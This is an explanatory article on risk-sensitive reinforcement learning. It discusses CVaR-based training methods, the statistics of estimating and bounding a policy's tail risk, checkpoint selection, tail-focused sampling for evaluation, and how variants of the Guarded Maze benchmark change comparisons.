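In a text maze, TailRL learned from starting policies that found the shortest path only 0.01% of the time, while GRPO and RLOO failed to learn from them. Its advantage largely disappeared when the starting policy succeeded more often. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same motivation and uses an objective that can be adjusted from the mean reward to the maximum.

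Ren and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about exploration. When they emphasised the best bundles rather than the worst, the model's answers quickly became less varied, and accuracy on one benchmark stalled at about 54% instead of reaching 56%. But in the programming task, TailRL's answers stayed much more varied than those of the mean-based methods.

These results don't directly conflict, because the two experiments defined the upper tail differently. Ren and colleagues rewarded bundles of answers to several questions, so an answer's weight depended partly on luck with the other questions. TailRL compares responses to the same prompt. We know of no experiment that compares RiskPO and TailRL on the same task.

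*Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise. It uses the lower tail for safety and the upper tail for novelty. For language models, we would choose between the tails based on whether anything checks the responses before use. A test suite can reject a thousand broken programs and keep one fast one, so the upper tail is worth improving. A chatbot usually sends its first response straight to the user, so the lower tail matters more.

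## Testing whether the trained policy has a better tail

Training on the tail doesn't guarantee a better tail. In the driving task, GCVaR ended with a worse CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient. We would judge a trained policy as follows:

1. Fix the risk level, the number of test episodes and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before seeing any results.
2. Run new episodes under the original environment conditions, without any sampler that made training harder.
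3. Estimate the mean and the CVaR, each with an interval.
4. Compare the policy with a risk-neutral one and with at least one other tail method, all trained for the same number of environment steps.
5. Repeat the training from several seeds.

The evaluator has to choose the risk level $\alpha$ before the test because it can change which behaviour ranks higher. With our round figures for the Guarded Maze, the short path has a CVaR of −22 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and −44 at $\alpha = 0.1$, while wandering always returns −32. Someone who chose $\alpha$ after the test could make either behaviour look safer.

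Mead and colleagues compare methods by environment steps, which matters when episodes differ in length. A batch of 400 maze episodes takes 64,000 steps if the agent wanders in every episode, but only 2,400 if it always takes the short path. The step count should also include any pretraining.

Greenberg and colleagues include the ordinary, risk-neutral policy gradient only to show the trade-off between the mean and the CVaR, since each method optimises its own objective. We think the comparison also helps check whether the task is suitable, because the task can't show that tail training helped if the risk-neutral policy has an equally good CVaR.

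The test should also run the policy the way people will use it. Greenberg and colleagues sampled actions during training but always took the most likely action in validation and testing. These two policies can have different tails.

With several seeds, we would calculate the CVaR of each trained policy and average the results. Suppose nine policies take the long path and return 2, and a tenth always wanders. The average CVaR is −1.4, but the 5% CVaR of all the episodes pooled together is −32. The average describes a typical training run, while the pooled figure describes the risk of using a policy from a randomly chosen run.

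### The standard error of an estimated CVaR

A small error in the estimated quantile barely affects the estimated CVaR. With $n$ independent test episodes, the standard error is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\text{SD}\left[(q-R)^+\right]}{\alpha\sqrt{n}}.$$

The standard deviation covers all the episodes, including those above the quantile, whose shortfall is zero.

Suppose returns below the quantile have an exponential tail, so that they fall short of it by $s$ points on average. The shortfall then has variance $\alpha(2-\alpha)s^2$, and the standard error is $s\sqrt{(2-\alpha)/(\alpha n)}$:

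| Test episodes | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.31$s$ | 0.71$s$ |
| 1,000 | 0.20$s$ | 0.45$s$ |
| 10,000 | 0.06$s$ | 0.14$s$ |

For the short path in the maze, $s$ is 32, so 1,000 episodes give a standard error of about 6 points at $\alpha = 0.05$. This is small enough to distinguish it from the long path, whose CVaR is 68 points higher. Closer comparisons take far more episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $0.5s$ between two policies at $\alpha = 0.01$, with the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 12,500 episodes for each.

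A common shortcut divides the standard deviation of the tail episodes, $s$, by the square root of their number. At $\alpha = 0.01$ with 1,000 episodes, this gives $0.32s$ instead of $0.45s$ because it ignores the uncertainty about where the tail begins.

If the simulator allows it, we would give both policies the same conditions in each episode. For each policy, we would calculate $\hat q - (\hat q - R_i)^+/\alpha$ for every episode, which averages to its estimated CVaR. The standard deviation of the paired differences, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, is the standard error of the difference in CVaR. This standard error is smaller than with separate episodes if the same conditions tend to be bad for both policies.

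The bootstrap also gives an interval, by recalculating the estimate on many random resamples of the test episodes. Greenberg and colleagues used it for their training curves. Neither method can account for a disaster that never occurred in the test. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 episodes makes up a tenth of the 1% tail, but a test of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of not including one.

### Bounds that hold for any number of episodes

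A finite-sample bound accounts for unseen disasters by assuming a limit on how bad they can be. Brown published one for CVaR in 2007, and *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives bounds that are usually tighter.

The following version needs only the lowest possible return, $a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true fraction of episodes at or below any given return exceeds the observed fraction by at most

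$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The worst case consistent with this puts a fraction $\epsilon$ of all episodes at $a$. If $\epsilon$ is less than $\alpha$, we fill the rest of the tail with the worst returns from the test:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\epsilon\, a + \int_0^{\alpha-\epsilon} \hat Q_x\,dx\right),$$

where $\hat Q_x$ is the observed quantile at level $x$.

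Suppose the lowest possible return is −100, every test episode returns 2, and we want 95% confidence at $\alpha = 0.05$. The bound is −77 with 1,000 episodes, −23 with 10,000 and −6 with 100,000. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound stays at −100 until we have about 15,000 episodes.

The bound is this loose because it allows the same error $\epsilon$ at every level, although we can estimate the frequency of very rare events more precisely. If none of 1,000 episodes returned less than 2, the true probability of such a return is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. Assuming that 0.3% of episodes return −100 gives a bound of −4 instead of −77.

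*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) is one source of sharper general results. For losses between 0 and 1, its error scales as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ instead of $1/(\alpha\sqrt{n})$. At $\alpha = 0.01$, this is ten times smaller. The bound also replaces the full range of losses under the square root with the CVaR, so it is tighter for a policy with small tail losses.

Readers who copy these formulas need to check which tail they describe. Thomas and Learned-Miller use the upper tail of losses, so their upper bound is the one that limits how bad a policy's returns can be. That bound was tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments but can be looser. Their lower bound is always tighter than Brown's with more than three samples. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a definition in the original paper that had confused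 the two tails.

These bounded-range results don't apply to a maze policy that might cross the guarded zone, because an exponential fee has no maximum. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) allows unbounded outcomes but assumes that extreme ones become rare quickly enough. One of its bounds depends on the distribution's mean, quantile and a variance parameter, which a tester usually doesn't know.

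Test conditions may also differ from real ones. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives bounds based on samples from a different distribution, provided we know the most it could differ from the true one. In the simple bound above, we would add that maximum difference to $\epsilon$. If the simulator could be wrong about the fraction of bad episodes by one percentage point, a fifth of the 5% tail could have the worst possible return, however many episodes we ran.

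### Choosing a checkpoint without inflating its score

Training produces many checkpoints of a policy, and the best validation CVaR among them is partly due to luck. Suppose 25 checkpoints all take the short path, and we test each on 1,000 episodes with a standard error of 6.3 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 25 will score about 12 points too high on average, at −54 instead of −66. With 50 checkpoints at $\alpha = 0.01$, the best score will be too high by about $s$ on average.

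The selection also favours dangerous checkpoints whose rare disasters happened not to occur in validation, and the scores of these checkpoints are the least accurate.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on validation episodes, then run new test episodes and report only their result. Greenberg and colleagues used separate test episodes for the final scores, so their results shouldn't be inflated in this way if those episodes were new. New test episodes correct the score but don't help us choose a better checkpoint. To do that, we would rerun the best few checkpoints on a larger validation set before the test, or use the last checkpoint.

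They also chose the ordinary policy by its validation mean and the other policies by their validation CVaR. Choosing by CVaR can improve the tail even if the training didn't, so some of the other policies' advantage could come from the selection. As a control, we would also choose a checkpoint from the ordinary run by its validation CVaR.

### Spending the test budget where it affects the tail

These tests need many episodes at small $\alpha$, because most complete episodes give little information about the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents TIS, a method that evaluates a fixed policy with less sampling when testers can start from any chosen state. TIS doesn't train the policy.

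TIS samples individual steps instead of complete episodes. For each state-action pair, the tester repeatedly observes the next reward and state to estimate their distribution, which Bourigault and colleagues call a *kernel*. Dynamic programming combines the estimated kernels into a distribution of whole-episode returns, which the tester uses to compute the CVaR.

The question is how many samples each kernel should get. Let $\sigma_g$ be the standard deviation of the effect that one sample from kernel $g$ has on the estimated CVaR, adding up its effects at every step where the kernel applies. With $n_g$ samples from each kernel, the mean squared error is approximately

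$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}.$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$.

Suppose a policy picks one of ten actions at random in a one-step episode. The first action returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise. Each of the others returns 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten actions have the same mean, variance and frequency, so allocating samples by these figures would give each action the same number. At $\alpha = 0.1$, however, the quantile is 1/3, and only the first action can return less than that. Putting nearly all the samples on that action reduces the mean squared error to a tenth of what equal sampling gives.

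In practice the tester doesn't know $\sigma_g$, so TIS estimates it first:

1. Take a small, equal number of pilot samples from every kernel.
2. Estimate the return distribution, its quantile and each $\sigma_g$ from them.
3. Divide most of the remaining budget in proportion to the estimated $\sigma_g$, and the rest equally.
4. Estimate the CVaR from the new samples only.

A short pilot may miss a rare disaster, so that its kernel gets too few samples. The *anchored* version protects against this by averaging the TIS shares with shares based on how often the policy reaches each kernel.

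Bourigault and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the error of TIS approaches that of the ideal allocation, even counting the pilot. In the limit, the anchored version's mean squared error is at most twice the ideal. There is no guarantee for a finite budget. The proofs assume a fixed, finite set of states and actions, independent samples, and returns on a fixed grid. They also assume the cutoff for the worst $\alpha$ falls strictly inside a group of tied returns, so that small errors don't move the quantile.

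TIS can be more or less accurate than equal sampling, depending on the task. In a task like the ten-action example, TIS with 400 samples per kernel had 0.16 times the mean squared error of equal sampling. When all ten kernels mattered equally, it had 4.3 times the error, and the anchored version had 1.5 times. In CliffWalking, a small grid task, TIS had 76% lower error than complete episodes for the same number of steps. It also did better than complete episodes in all 18 versions of an inventory problem.

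They also tested workflows in which a language model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with six model calls per run, plain TIS did worse than equal sampling for two of the six models. The anchored version had less than a tenth of equal sampling's error for all six models and the lowest error of any method for five.

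On financial questions from the FinQA benchmark, with three calls per run and the larger budgets, the anchored version beat complete runs for Phi-4-mini, but complete runs were better for Qwen3-4B. A variant that replaced the tail score with a score for the mean return was usually better still.

That last result has a simple explanation. If fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs return less than the maximum $x^*$, the tail contains every imperfect run plus some perfect ones, and

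$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}.$$

Estimating the CVaR is then the same problem as estimating the mean, and the mean score is easier to learn. Bourigault and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets of shares after the pilot and using the tail score only if the two sets differ enough.

The language-model tests sampled from stored response distributions, so they don't measure the cost of live calls. The workflows were unusually well suited to TIS. Each prompt contained only the question, the latest answer and its confidence, so the same state kept recurring and its samples could be reused for several steps. An agent that sees its whole conversation history rarely returns to the same state, so we expect TIS to help much less there.

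### How versions of the maze change the result

An accurate CVaR is still a score on a particular task, and small changes to the task can reverse a comparison. The Guarded Maze now exists in several versions:

| Version | Safe and short paths | Step penalties | Guarded zone | Return from wandering | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and colleagues | About 14 and 6 steps | First 32 steps only | 20% chance of a fee with mean 32 | −32 | 0.05 |
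| Mead and colleagues, continuous | About 14 and 6 | Every step, up to 161 | Same | −161 | 0.05 |
| Mead and colleagues, discrete | 14 and 6 | Every step, up to 100 | Noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 30 | −100 | 0.2 |
| Luo and Delage | 11 and 9 | Every step, up to 100 | Same noise | −100 | 0.1 |

With the 32-step limit, wandering has a better CVaR than the short path. Without the limit, the short path has the better CVaR, which makes it harder to leave. But removing the limit also makes slow progress easier to reward. In the original maze, every success after step 32 returns −16, however late it comes. Without the limit, reaching the target at step 60 returns 40 points more than reaching it at step 100.

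The path lengths affect how easily a policy discovers the safe route. Suppose an untrained policy has an 80% chance of taking each correct step. It completes a 9-step path without a mistake about 1.6 times as often as an 11-step path, but it completes a 6-step path about six times as often as a 14-step path. Luo and Delage's maze, which has the 9-step and 11-step paths, therefore provides many more examples of the safe route relative to the short one, so success there is weak evidence that a method would succeed in the other layout.

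The guarded zone also affects how strongly the mean return favours the short, risky path. In the original maze, the average fee offsets most of what this path saves in steps. In the discrete versions, the noise has zero mean, so the short path keeps its full advantage in mean return, which is 8 points in the version by Mead and colleagues and 2 in Luo and Delage's. The discrete maze of Mead and colleagues therefore gives the strongest incentive to take the risky path, although its higher $\alpha$ provides more tail episodes.

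A two-point difference in the mean is also hard to detect, because with noise of standard deviation 30, the average return of 20 short-path episodes has a standard error of almost 7 points. Luo and Delage therefore plot both the policy's return and how often it takes the safe path. In their other two tasks, they plot the CVaR and a similar measure of behaviour, such as how often the lander comes down on the side without noise.

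This kind of measurement requires a task in which it is clear which behaviour is cautious. That isn't clear for Ant and HalfCheetah, the two walking robots that Luo and Delage dropped, which can move forwards and backwards. They describe designing tasks with a well-defined and practically relevant risk-averse goal as a research problem in its own right.
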